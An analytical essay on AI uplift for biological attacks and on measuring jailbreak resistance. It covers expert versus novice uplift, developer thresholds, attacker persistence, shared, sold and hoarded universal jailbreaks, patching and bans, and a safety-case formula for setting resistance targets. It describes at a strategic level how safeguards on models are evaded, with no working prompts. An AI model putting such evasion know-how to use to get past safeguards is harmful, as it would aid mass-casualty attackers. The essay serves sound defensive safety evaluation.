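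For trained biologists, the evidence is mostly indirect. Transformer reports that in exercises run by Google and Anthropic, models generally helped experts work faster but confused novices with flattery, missing detail and poor strategic judgement. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because an expert can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next, while a novice may follow bad advice for days. If this is the usual pattern, Righetti's scenario is wrong about which group gains more, at least for the models of 2025.

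Better software could reduce the expert's advantage. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in a database of AI predictions and found the results hard to interpret. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years people will hand such work to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. That would help attackers in the less trained tiers most, because they can't use the tools now.

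Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. This is compatible with Righetti's figures, by which one biologist is as dangerous as 47 science graduates even in his AI scenario.

### Can people learn laboratory skill from text?

The disagreement about uplift is partly about tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. If attackers can't learn this skill without a teacher, most amateurs will fail even with perfect explanations from a chatbot, and safeguards can focus on stopping people with training.

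Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this view in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that living organisms change and react unpredictably to handling, so anyone developing a biological weapon faces a long period of trial and error. In their view, acquiring the skill to handle pathogens is a greater barrier than getting the materials. They add that if these weapons were simple to make, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results in the past.

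In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that the models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

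The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can do difficult technical work, but we can't tell from one success how many others tried and gave up. Explosives also lack the unpredictability that Lentzos and colleagues emphasise. A model that gives accurate instructions to two specialists may help a novice much less, because the novice has to ask the right questions and then carry out the instructions.

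The historical evidence isn't decisive for the other side either. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed pointed out that many of the best-known examples of tacit knowledge date from the 1980s and 1990s, before simpler procedures, commercial kits and video tutorials. Jasper Götting of SecureBio doubts that such knowledge is really impossible to put into words. He was surprised when OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on a test meant to measure it. He suggested to Transformer that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't hold all the details in their heads without years of experience, a limit that language models don't have.

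The laboratory trial gives some support to both sides. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells with no teacher, although this task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work, but not in person. Very few assembled the DNA correctly, partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Better models could fix that problem without improving anyone's manual skill.

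So some amateurs seem able to overcome their lack of tacit knowledge, and it would be unwise to rely on that obstacle in place of safeguards. But accurate text may not turn most amateurs into competent virologists. Righetti takes a similar middle position, following a 2018 US National Academies report which concluded that a person with relatively common laboratory skills could recreate a known virus, though such a person is already well ahead of a complete beginner.

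### The tiers in developers' thresholds

Developers set thresholds for when a model needs strong safeguards, based partly on which attackers it could help. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it could help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is closer to Righetti's science graduates than to the general public. A model is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

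Anthropic's two thresholds are similar. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. CB-2 covers new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, and the typical attacker is a team with experts and moderate resources.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic technical training | High, CB-1 | not named |
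| Experts and expert-backed teams | not named | Critical, CB-2 |

Neither company has a threshold specifically for trained people who want to make a known weapon, though they account for 74% of the risk in Righetti's baseline. A model that can help a science graduate with a known virus will usually help a biologist too, so the lower threshold should still lead the developer to add safeguards. But the developer may then design and test those safeguards with amateurs in mind.

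Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that a model between the two thresholds can seriously help skilled attackers, the group CB-2 was written for. The company said that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true because CB-2 requires help with a new kind of weapon.

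In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Transformer quotes, Anthropic said it had "a limited understanding of the threat actors", partly because it lacked access to restricted information. That makes it hard for the company to know whether its thresholds describe the right people.

### Skill in biology and skill at jailbreaking

An attacker who wants help from a safeguarded model needs enough knowledge of the field to use its answers and enough skill with language models to get them. Anthropic separates the two in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale has four components:

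- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak can score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation, or the reverse. The capability gain is lower if the attacker must be an expert to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, because the attacker is still supplying the judgement. Capability gain also depends on what other tools are available. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe before other tools could find the flaw,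 but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale covers only cybersecurity. It scores a jailbreak that speeds up experts higher than one that helps only novices, which could be a problem if the scale were copied for biology. In Righetti's scenario, most of the added deaths come from people with little laboratory training, so a biological version would also have to account for how many people a jailbreak helps and how likely they are to attack.

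There is little direct evidence on whether people who are good at biology are also good at jailbreaking. The skills are different enough that many virologists probably don't know how to get past a classifier, and many skilled jailbreakers know no virology. If the two skills were unrelated, safeguards would reduce each tier's uplift by about the same proportion.

But biologists have other advantages. They need less help, so they have fewer dangerous questions to ask, and they can present those questions as ordinary research. Righetti gives them a higher chance of getting past real-world obstacles because they have a believable explanation for what they buy. The same explanation could help them get access to the less restricted models that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to approved scientists. Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the 2001 letters, would probably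 have qualified for access.

Sometimes an attacker needs hardly any skill at jailbreaking. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse, despite the models' safeguards. This result is self-reported, and such information may not be enough to build anything. But if novices can easily get past a safeguard, it won't stop specialists. A published universal jailbreak also lets unskilled attackers past safeguards, because anyone can copy it. Attackers then differ in their knowledge of the field, which is much harder to copy.

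Even a moderate link between skill in biology and skill at getting past safeguards can lead a developer to overestimate its safeguards. Suppose half of all biologists could get past an AI's safeguards, but only 5% of everyone else could. Biologists make up so few of the people in Righetti's model that the average would still be almost exactly 5%. A developer that tested a random sample of those people would conclude that its safeguards removed 95% of the uplift, leaving about 1,200 added deaths a year in his main AI scenario. The true figure would be about 2,600, and biologists would account for 59% of those deaths.

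## How much effort will attackers spend before they give up?

Getting past a safeguard takes time as well as skill, and people who set out to do something difficult often give up. A safeguard can therefore be useful even if anyone could eventually defeat it. It stops an attacker if defeating it requires more time, money or risk than that attacker will accept.

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Clymer et al. therefore measure safeguards by the effort needed to evade them. In Clymer et al.'s model, every attacker has a "willingness to pay", which is the time they will spend on the whole project before quitting. Time spent on jailbreaks counts towards this limit, as does time in the laboratory, so a delay can make an attacker quit even if that delay alone would not have stopped them.

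Righetti gives an example of how much speed matters. Ten people will each spend at least a month trying to make a weapon, but only two of them will spend three months. One month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries, with a 50% chance overall. An average of 1.8 of the ten succeed. If AI lets everyone fit three tries into one month, the average rises to five. A safeguard that only slowed people down to their old pace would prevent 3.2 of those five successes.

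However stubborn they are, sensible attackers also won't spend more time jailbreaking a model than it would save them. If it would save them three months of work, they have no reason to spend four months on the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts may sometimes be able to settle the question just by comparing these two amounts of time. In less obvious cases, a developer needs an estimate of how long attackers will keep trying, which it can use to calculate how hard its model must be to jailbreak.

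### Righetti's persistence curve

Righetti starts with people who have put in a month of effort and estimates that about half of those remaining continue each time the duration doubles, with a plausible range of 35% to 70%. The table compares his estimates with some of the evidence behind them.

| Time spent | Righetti's estimate (90% range) | Survey, as given in his main text | Known CBRN plots | Known plots by lone attackers |
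|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% (20 to 60%) | 35% | over 46% | over 67% |
| 6 months | 16% (7 to 40%) | 15% | over 38% | over 33% |
| 12 months | 8% (2 to 30%) | 5% | over 23% | over 7% |
| 24 months | 4% (1 to 20%) | 1% | over 8% | over 7% |

The last two columns come from Rose Hadshar, who used public reports to judge how long each plot took. She examined 13 CBRN plots since the Second World War and 14 plots by lone attackers since September 2001, most of which involved explosives. With so few cases, the figure for two years in each column represents about one plotter. These figures are lower bounds because the police ended many of the plots, and some of the people they arrested would have carried on.

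The persistence curve should leave out those arrests if it describes determination. A developer who wants to know how many attacks a delay would prevent has a reason to include them, because a longer project gives the police more time to find the plotter. But Righetti's model already covers the police in its factor for operational success, so including arrests in the curve would count them twice.

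Righetti's next source is a dataset by Gill and colleagues on how lone attackers in North America and Europe prepared. About half did something comparable to firearms training, and about a quarter something comparable to raising money. Righetti sorted these activities by how much effort they seemed to need, and found that the share of attackers who did them halved with each step up. He assigned the steps to one, two and four months himself, so the dataset supports a steep decline but doesn't show how quickly people drop out over time.

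The survey of specialists and superforecasters appears to give a thinner curve, in which only 1% last two years. But Righetti's appendix reports different answers to what seems to be the same question. There, both groups estimated that 50% last three months, 20 to 25% last six months, and 8% last a year, with no figure for two years. These estimates are more pessimistic than his own curve at three and six months and match it at twelve. Readers would need to know which version is right before relying on the thinner curve.

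He also looked at how long people persist with ordinary goals. In one dieting study, 71% of participants remained after three months and 44% after six. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, but it makes it more plausible that most people would abandon something much harder and more dangerous within a few months.

Databases tend to miss abandoned plots, so the attackers they record look more persistent than attackers as a whole. But someone who chooses a biological weapon over a gun may be unusually determined, which would bias the evidence the other way. American lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, which seems to contradict a curve on which 4% last two years. Part of the explanation is that a person can plot for five years and do only a few months of work.

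When half of the remaining people drop out each time the duration doubles, someone who has lasted six months has an even chance of lasting six more, and someone who has lasted a year has an even chance of lasting another year. A delay therefore removes casual attackers much faster than stubborn ones. On Righetti's curve, and at the 2.6 attempts a year that follow from his rates, about one attacker a decade would last two years. On the survey curve, where fewer people last that long, it would be one in 38 years. If attackers are thirty times rarer, as Righetti's appendix suggests, even his curve gives fewer than one in 250 years.

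### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

The best public measurements are of how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the later system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, and the jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

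Progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who works on safeguards at UK AISI, reported similar contrasts the same month. Biological misuse took five hours to unlock, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. Resistance depended instead on how much work the company had put into the model's defences.

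Newer results are mostly about cybersecurity. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026, UK AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. For GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, they found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. These times are close to the seven hours from 2025, but they don't show that biological safeguards haven't improved. Cyber requests are harder to police because so many are legitimate, and the institute has often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology.

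OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about five. Finding a jailbreak doesn't necessarily take five times as long, because an attacker can keep whatever works and discard the rest. Newer models also aren't always more robust. The GPT-6.2 models did worse than Astra in early tests.

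Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves, on a scale no amateur could match. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 an hour, the search would cost $700,000 to $1.4 million, while the novice in the model by Clymer and colleagues has less than $30,000. The search still missed some weaknesses, since UK AISI expected more testing to turn up further jailbreaks like the ones it had reported.

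### Why expert hours are not novice hours

UK AISI expects that a novice would need "far longer" than seven hours to develop a jailbreak like the one its expert found. That could mean 20 times as long as the expert or 100 times as long, and the share of attackers who give up depends heavily on which. Suppose an attack takes three months of full-time work with an unsafeguarded model, at 160 hours a month. On Righetti's curve, adding seven hours would make only 1 or 2% of the attackers who would have lasted three months give up. If a novice needs 20 times as long as the expert, 23% of them give up, and if a novice needs 100 times as long, 59% do.

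Some novices would never succeed, so no multiple would apply to them. An expert knows methods from earlier models and can tell whether a failed attempt came close to working. Institute staff also had help that an outsider would lack. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's work with government testers, describes non-public resources, specially configured systems and roughly weekly meetings with OpenAI. It also reports that this access exposed failures that outside attackers would find harder to reproduce.

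Red teamers can also fail repeatedly without being banned. Clymer and colleagues propose to correct for this by telling red teamers when the system would have banned them and adding time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. Some ways of doing that are illegal, so experts have to estimate how long those would take.

A novice who finds a jailbreak still has to recognise a useful answer. UK AISI measured how long it takes to make a model comply, and it cautions that compliance doesn't show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could understand it. The time a novice wastes on bad advice should count towards the effort an attack takes, even though the safeguard didn't cause it.

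The expert figures may also be too high for other reasons. The institute measures how long it takes to find a strong universal jailbreak, but someone who needs only a few particular answers may manage with something weaker. Most novices in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting risky information from the models available at the time. Automation could also replace some of the expertise. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers get tools like this, hours of human work will be a poor measure of how hard an attack is, and computing budgets and access to the tools will matter more.

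### Jailbreaks that people share or sell

These comparisons all assume that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. Suppose each person looking for a universal jailbreak has a 1% chance of finding one in a given week. A lone attacker would probably give up long before succeeding. But if a thousand people are looking, about ten find one every week. Even if only one finder in a hundred posts it publicly, there is about a 10% chance that somebody posts one in any given week and a 99% chance that somebody does within a year, and the attacker then only has to find the post.

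Clymer and colleagues make the same point about the period after release, when a much larger group starts probing the model. The 10-minute result from UK AISI shows how little effort it takes to defeat a safeguard once somebody has published a way around it, since the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public.

The number of people looking for jailbreaks can matter more than the number of attackers. If a jailbreak is public, easy to use and still working, each attacker needs little effort, whether there is one attacker or a hundred. How soon such a jailbreak appears depends on the skill of the best person looking for one. A red team's average time to find a jailbreak is therefore misleading. Its fastest member's time is a better guide, though even that person may be slower than the best of several thousand hobbyists.

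Attackers who buy a jailbreak have to pay for it and find a seller they trust. Copying a jailbreak costs nothing, so a seller could offer it cheaply to many buyers, but each buyer makes the developer more likely to find out about it. Sellers who want a jailbreak to keep working will probably charge a few customers a high price. That would favour organised criminals over a lone amateur with a few thousand dollars.

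Clymer and colleagues would let the red team buy jailbreaks on those markets with a novice's budget, which would show whether a novice could afford one. A bounty programme provides similar information, because it shows how much finders will accept. If a large reward goes unclaimed for months, jailbreaks may be hard to find, or the people who have them may expect to earn more elsewhere.

### Patches, bans and reports to the police

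A shared jailbreak helps an attacker only while it works. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks people report to it, adds defences against them, and tests again. Suppose a new universal jailbreak becomes public four times a year. If the developer takes a week to fix each one, attackers have a working jailbreak about 8% of the time. If each fix takes two months, that rises to about two thirds. How quickly the developer patches a jailbreak can therefore matter more than how long it took to find.

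Long attacks give the developer time to respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example settings, expected harm took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still had months of work to do. A developer that could respond within one month would have had time to fix the problem or restrict access. The three-month figure depends on invented inputs, but the reasoning applies to any attack that needs a model's help over a long period. Patching helps less against someone who collects most of what they need before the fix arrives.

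A patch may also stop only the reported jailbreak. The Decoder reports that UK AISI could not verify how well OpenAI's final changes to GPT-5.5 worked. Developers also can't patch copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Measuring an attacker's effort in hours leaves out the risk of being banned or reported to the police. If each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the user banned, someone who makes 100 failed attempts has an 87% chance of losing the account. A banned user has to spend time getting a new account, but a police report could end the whole project. Some people who are willing to spend six months on an attack might not accept even a small risk of the police visiting, and an attacker who expects to die in the attack may still fear being stopped first.

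These measures work best against people who search for their own jailbreaks, since they fail often and every failure can attract attention. Someone who copies a reliable jailbreak fails less often, but their successful requests can still attract attention later, because OpenAI also looks for misuse after the model has answered. Astra is also more cautious with requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so a jailbreak that worked for a hobbyist with a clean account may fail for someone who has already aroused suspicion.

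### Attackers who save their best jailbreaks

Another reason why a strong jailbreak may not spread is that its owner wants to keep it. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier for developers to discover, while waiting gives the attacker a more capable model to use it on. It represents the choice with a simple formula. If a jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months and models double in capability every *τ* months, the expected value of waiting *Δ* months is:

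*2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)*

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is how much more it is worth, assuming each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value. The best delay is *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative. The post uses a doubling time *τ* of 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. If the half-life *h* is three months, it is best for the owner to use the jailbreak at once. If it is six months, the best delay is about four months, which raises the expected value by 22%. If it is a year, the best delay is 13 months, and the expected value nearly doubles.

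Nobody knows how long an unused jailbreak typically keeps working. The post compares jailbreaks to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that defenders haven't discovered, and cites an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that these typically survive for about five years. Jailbreaks may well not last as long, because developers retrain and replace their models far more often than most software companies rewrite their products. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tests to make sure that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work. Those tests can't include a jailbreak that its owner has never used, although new training may happen to block it anyway.

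The argument fits a well-funded group better than a lone attacker. Its example is an exploit that earns $100 in illicit profit now and $200 after one doubling. A mass-casualty attacker's gains don't grow steadily like this. If today's model is good enough for the attack, waiting adds little, and if it isn't, there is no point in using the jailbreak yet. Many attackers would also lose interest while waiting. On Righetti's curve, only 8% would work on a project for a year, though waiting is easier than working.

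The post concludes that if hoarding is common, the jailbreaks developers see are weaker than the ones that exist, and a model could seem safer than it is until somebody has a reason to use the better ones. Hoarding makes safeguards look better than they are against organised groups. But it also protects against amateurs by keeping strong jailbreaks away from them, since they depend on what others share and would benefit most from a public one.

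### When individual effort is the right measure

How long an individual attacker will persist is a good measure of how robust safeguards must be when attackers have to find their own jailbreaks and keep them working. This condition most plausibly holds for biological safeguards on the best-defended closed models, where a novice needs many answers over several months, developers fix public jailbreaks quickly, and repeated failure leads to a ban. There, an extra month of work for each attacker causes some of them to quit.

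When a universal jailbreak stays public for months, the developer should instead ask how often an unskilled person can get one, how long it works and what it costs. A red team could fail to jailbreak a model in 200 hours, but the safeguards would still offer little protection if someone else published a jailbreak the following week. Tests before release can't answer these questions, so Clymer and colleagues want the red team to continue for as long as the model is available.

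The measure also works poorly for groups. One member can work on jailbreaks while the others work in the laboratory, so the group's total effort doesn't depend on one person's patience. Specialists need fewer answers than novices, so a delay on each answer slows them less. An attack that takes days instead of months may be over before the attacker loses patience or the developer can respond.

An attacker who gives up on one model can try another. Some of the recent systems that UK AISI tested could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took experts many hours. If one of the weaker systems is capable enough for the attack, its safeguards determine how much effort the attacker needs. The institute expects this problem to grow, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly. Strong safeguards on the leading models can delay when dangerous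 help becomes easy to get, giving governments and others time to prepare.

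## How can a target for jailbreak resistance be calculated?

A developer can set a target for jailbreak resistance by starting from its limit on expected harm and working backwards to the delay that safeguards must cause. Clymer and colleagues built a model that calculates expected harm from a measured delay, but the same formulas work in reverse. The required delay depends heavily on the inputs. In the examples below, it ranges from about six months to more than 20 years for a tenfold cut in an AI model's added risk.

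### What goes into the model

The model is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To argue that the AI stays under the limit T, the developer has to show that the AI could seriously raise the risk only by helping novices along a route to harm that the developer has studied. It also has to show that its tests don't overestimate how well the safeguards work, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

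The calculation itself needs six inputs:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts a year.
- *D* is the expected damage per success, for instance in deaths.
- *f(t)* describes how much time attackers invest before they stop.
- *p(t)* is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time *t*. It has one version for a world without the AI and another for an AI with no safeguards.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day if the AI answered everything.
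- *E(r)* is the evasion cost, the time it takes to get *r* of those requests answered despite the safeguards.

Experts on the threat estimate the first three quantities and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate *Q* and the chance of success with an unprotected model, using tests of the model's dangerous abilities. Only the evasion cost comes from testing the safeguards.

To measure jailbreak resistance, experts write a set of harmful requests, or safer stand-ins, that covers each stage of an attack. Red teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer plots the number answered against the time spent. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from an unprotected model. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests and submit a new answer every five minutes, learning their score each time. Real attackers have neither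 advantage, so the test should underestimate the time they would need. Clymer and colleagues also advise against using red teamers who own shares in the company, since they would profit from the model's release.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives an idea of what such a curve looks like. In a public challenge, participants tried to get eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of the company's classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. After succeeding on seven questions, each spent at least three more hours on the last one, so they still needed hours of work after finding a method that mostly worked.

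The 50-hour average leaves out the 335 people who never finished, so it understates how long a typical skilled person would need. The four who finished also had help from an automatic grader, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of its feedback. Their answers contained about 69% of the graded detail that an unprotected model gave, though they had little reason to improve an answer once it passed.

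### From inputs to expected harm

Expected harm per year is:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers invest each amount of time. In an example with invented numbers and only three kinds of attacker, it becomes a sum of three terms. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, each success kills 10,000 people, and safeguards double the time every stage of an attack takes.

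| Time invested | Attempts | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 30 | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 2% | 5% | 2% |
| Expected successes | | 0.35 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected deaths | | 3,500 | 11,000 | 5,000 |

In the last column, someone who invests 12 months gets only as far as six months would have taken them with an unprotected model, so their chance drops from 5% to 2%. The model's contribution is the difference between expected harm with it and expected harm without it:

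*U = R(with safeguards) − R(without AI)*

Here it falls from 7,500 deaths a year to 1,500, which would still exceed a limit of 1,000.

Clymer and colleagues' formula for the risk without AI appears to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for an unprotected AI, although their own definitions call for the curve without AI. As printed, the formula gives 5,000 − 11,000 in this example, so releasing the model would seem to save 6,000 lives a year. Even a model with no safeguards would seem to add no risk. Their explanation makes the intended calculation clear, but a developer that copied the printed formula would approve almost any model.

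The rule for how safeguards change the success curve is:

*p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)*

Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, so 90 requests take 30 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success by day 90 as they would have had by day 30 without safeguards. The safeguards delay success but don't make it impossible, and expected harm falls because fewer attackers are still working by the later date.

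### Working backwards to a delay

Clymer and colleagues don't publish a target in months, so this example is not from their paper. Suppose an attack takes three months of work with an unprotected model, nobody can succeed without AI, and everyone who completes the work has the same chance of success. To cut the risk tenfold, the developer must delay attackers long enough that only a tenth as many complete the work.

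Righetti's central estimate is that half of the remaining attackers drop out each time the attack's duration doubles, so the share who last *t* months is proportional to 1/*t*. Cutting that share to a tenth requires making the attack take ten times as long, so the safeguards have to add 27 months to extend it from 3 months to 30.

The survey answers in Righetti's main text imply that attackers are less patient, with 35% lasting three months, 5% lasting a year and 1% lasting two years. The share still trying falls tenfold, from 35% to 3.5%, after about 14 months, so safeguards would have to add about 11 months. If 70% of attackers continue each time the required time doubles, the highest rate in Righetti's own range, safeguards would have to add about 260 months, or nearly 22 years.

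The developer then has to convert months of a novice's time into something it can test. At 160 hours a month, 27 months is 4,320 hours. If skilled red teamers need 50 hours, as the four finishers did in Anthropic's challenge, the safeguards meet the target only if novices take at least 86 times as long, and nobody has measured that ratio.

An average delay of 27 months may also be far from enough. Suppose half of the attackers find a working jailbreak at once and the other half need 54 months. The average is still 27 months, but the risk falls only 1.9-fold instead of tenfold. If more than one attacker in ten can get a jailbreak immediately, no delay for the others can cut the risk tenfold. This is why Clymer and colleagues treat the effort needed to evade safeguards as a distribution. A developer that reports only a mean or a median leaves out the most important information, which is how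 many attackers face little or no delay.

### More attackers or a stricter limit

The required reduction is the expected harm from an unprotected model divided by the limit. It is therefore ten times larger if there are ten times as many attempts or if the limit is ten times stricter. The table uses the same three-month attack. It assumes that each attempt would have a 1% chance of success with an unprotected model, counting the attackers who give up early, and that each success kills 10,000 people. The main figures assume that half of attackers continue at each doubling of time, and the figures in brackets assume 35%, which is close to the survey curve.

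| Attempts per year | Delay for a limit of 10,000 deaths a year | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | none | 27 months (11) |
| 100 | none | 27 months (11) | 297 months (60) |
| 1,000 | 27 months (11) | 297 months (60) | 2,997 months (284) |

A delay of 297 months is almost 25 years, and no red team could show that safeguards achieve it. A developer that gets a result like this can't meet its limit by slowing attackers down. It would have to offer the dangerous abilities only to people it has vetted, or remove those abilities from the model.

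Measures outside the model also lower the target. Clymer and colleagues point out that better preparation by society would reduce the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage if it does, and the formula includes both. In the 27-month example, a public-health response that halved deaths would reduce the required cut from tenfold to fivefold and the delay from 27 months to 12.

Cautious estimates raise the target, and their effects multiply. If a developer doubled its estimates of both the number of attempts and the deaths per success, it would need a 40-fold cut, and the delay would rise from 27 months to 117. Clymer and colleagues want every input to be conservative, but they also warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

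### Attackers who could manage without AI

The 27-month figure is based on the assumption that nobody could succeed without AI. Suppose instead that the same attackers could do the work in 12 months without AI and in three with it. Safeguards that add nine months would then remove all of the AI's contribution, because an attacker would finish just as quickly without it.

Cutting the contribution tenfold requires a target of a little over six months if half of attackers continue at each doubling. Across Righetti's range of 35% to 70%, the target is between five and seven months, so the disagreement about persistence hardly matters. Ten times as many attackers would raise the target only from about six months to just under nine.

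In hours, six months is about 1,000, and novices would have to be only about 20 times slower than the finishers in Anthropic's challenge.

The formulas in the paper don't include this ceiling. They assume a novice sends the AI the same requests in the same order however long jailbreaking takes, and never switches to books or search engines. Very strong safeguards would therefore make the calculated risk lower than it would be without AI. The real risk could fall that low if people wasted months on jailbreaks and gave up, but a careful developer shouldn't count on it.

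The right target depends on whether AI mainly speeds up people who would have succeeded anyway or enables people who would otherwise have failed. In Righetti's main scenario, ten in eleven of the science graduates who succeed in the laboratory would have failed without AI, compared with half of the trained biologists. The longer target is therefore the better guide for graduates, who also add most of the risk in that scenario. If AI helps novices as little as the best laboratory trial found, the longer target applies to far fewer people.

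### How quickly must the developer respond?

Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak to show how fast a developer must respond if every safeguard fails after release. In the simulation, attackers begin at random times, and anyone partway through an attack when the jailbreak appears keeps their progress and continues as fast as someone with an unprotected model.

In the example, the risk crosses the limit after three months and later levels off at a higher rate. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month of seeing the risk rise, so it has about two months to notice the rise. The developer would probably learn of a public jailbreak in that time, but it might miss a private one.

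In its safety case, the developer therefore has to show both that the risk is low on the day of release and that, if its safeguards failed completely, the risk would stay under the limit long enough for the developer to respond. More attackers make this harder, because the risk starts closer to the limit and crosses it sooner.

The lag can be much shorter if safeguards slow attackers throughout the project instead of only at the start. Take the attack that needs three months with an unprotected model and 30 with safeguards. If attackers spend the 27 extra months looking for one universal jailbreak and only then start work, a newly published jailbreak lets all of them start at once, but none can finish for three months, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

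If the delay is spread evenly over the project, each month of progress takes ten months. If the safeguards fail after someone has worked for 29 months, that person then needs three more days to finish. If half of attackers continue at each doubling, about as many would succeed in the first month after the jailbreak as in a normal year. Fixing the jailbreak within a week would limit this to about as many as in two and a half normal months. In Anthropic's challenge, the last question alone still took at least three hours, which suggests that at least part of the delay is spread out.

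Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that a jailbreak exposing a basic weakness might take weeks or months to fix. Training a new classifier took only 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. In one test, training on variations of earlier attacks cut the success rate of later ones from 11% to 0.53%. But Anthropic said in its February 2026 risk report that jailbreaks found through its bounty programme and outside testers "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It knew of no highly effective universal jailbreak that had been public during the previous six months or more.

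In 2025 the company had expected such jailbreaks to be public on one day in every five to ten, or less often. If an attacker needs three months of daily answers and can get them only on those days, the project takes 15 to 30 months. The 30-month figure happens to match the tenfold target. But this calculation holds only if attackers can't save up their questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak is public. Clymer and colleagues make the same assumption, that a novice gains nothing from more than a few answers a day. Waiting for a jailbreak is also easier than working on the project, so fewer people would give up than the persistence curve implies.

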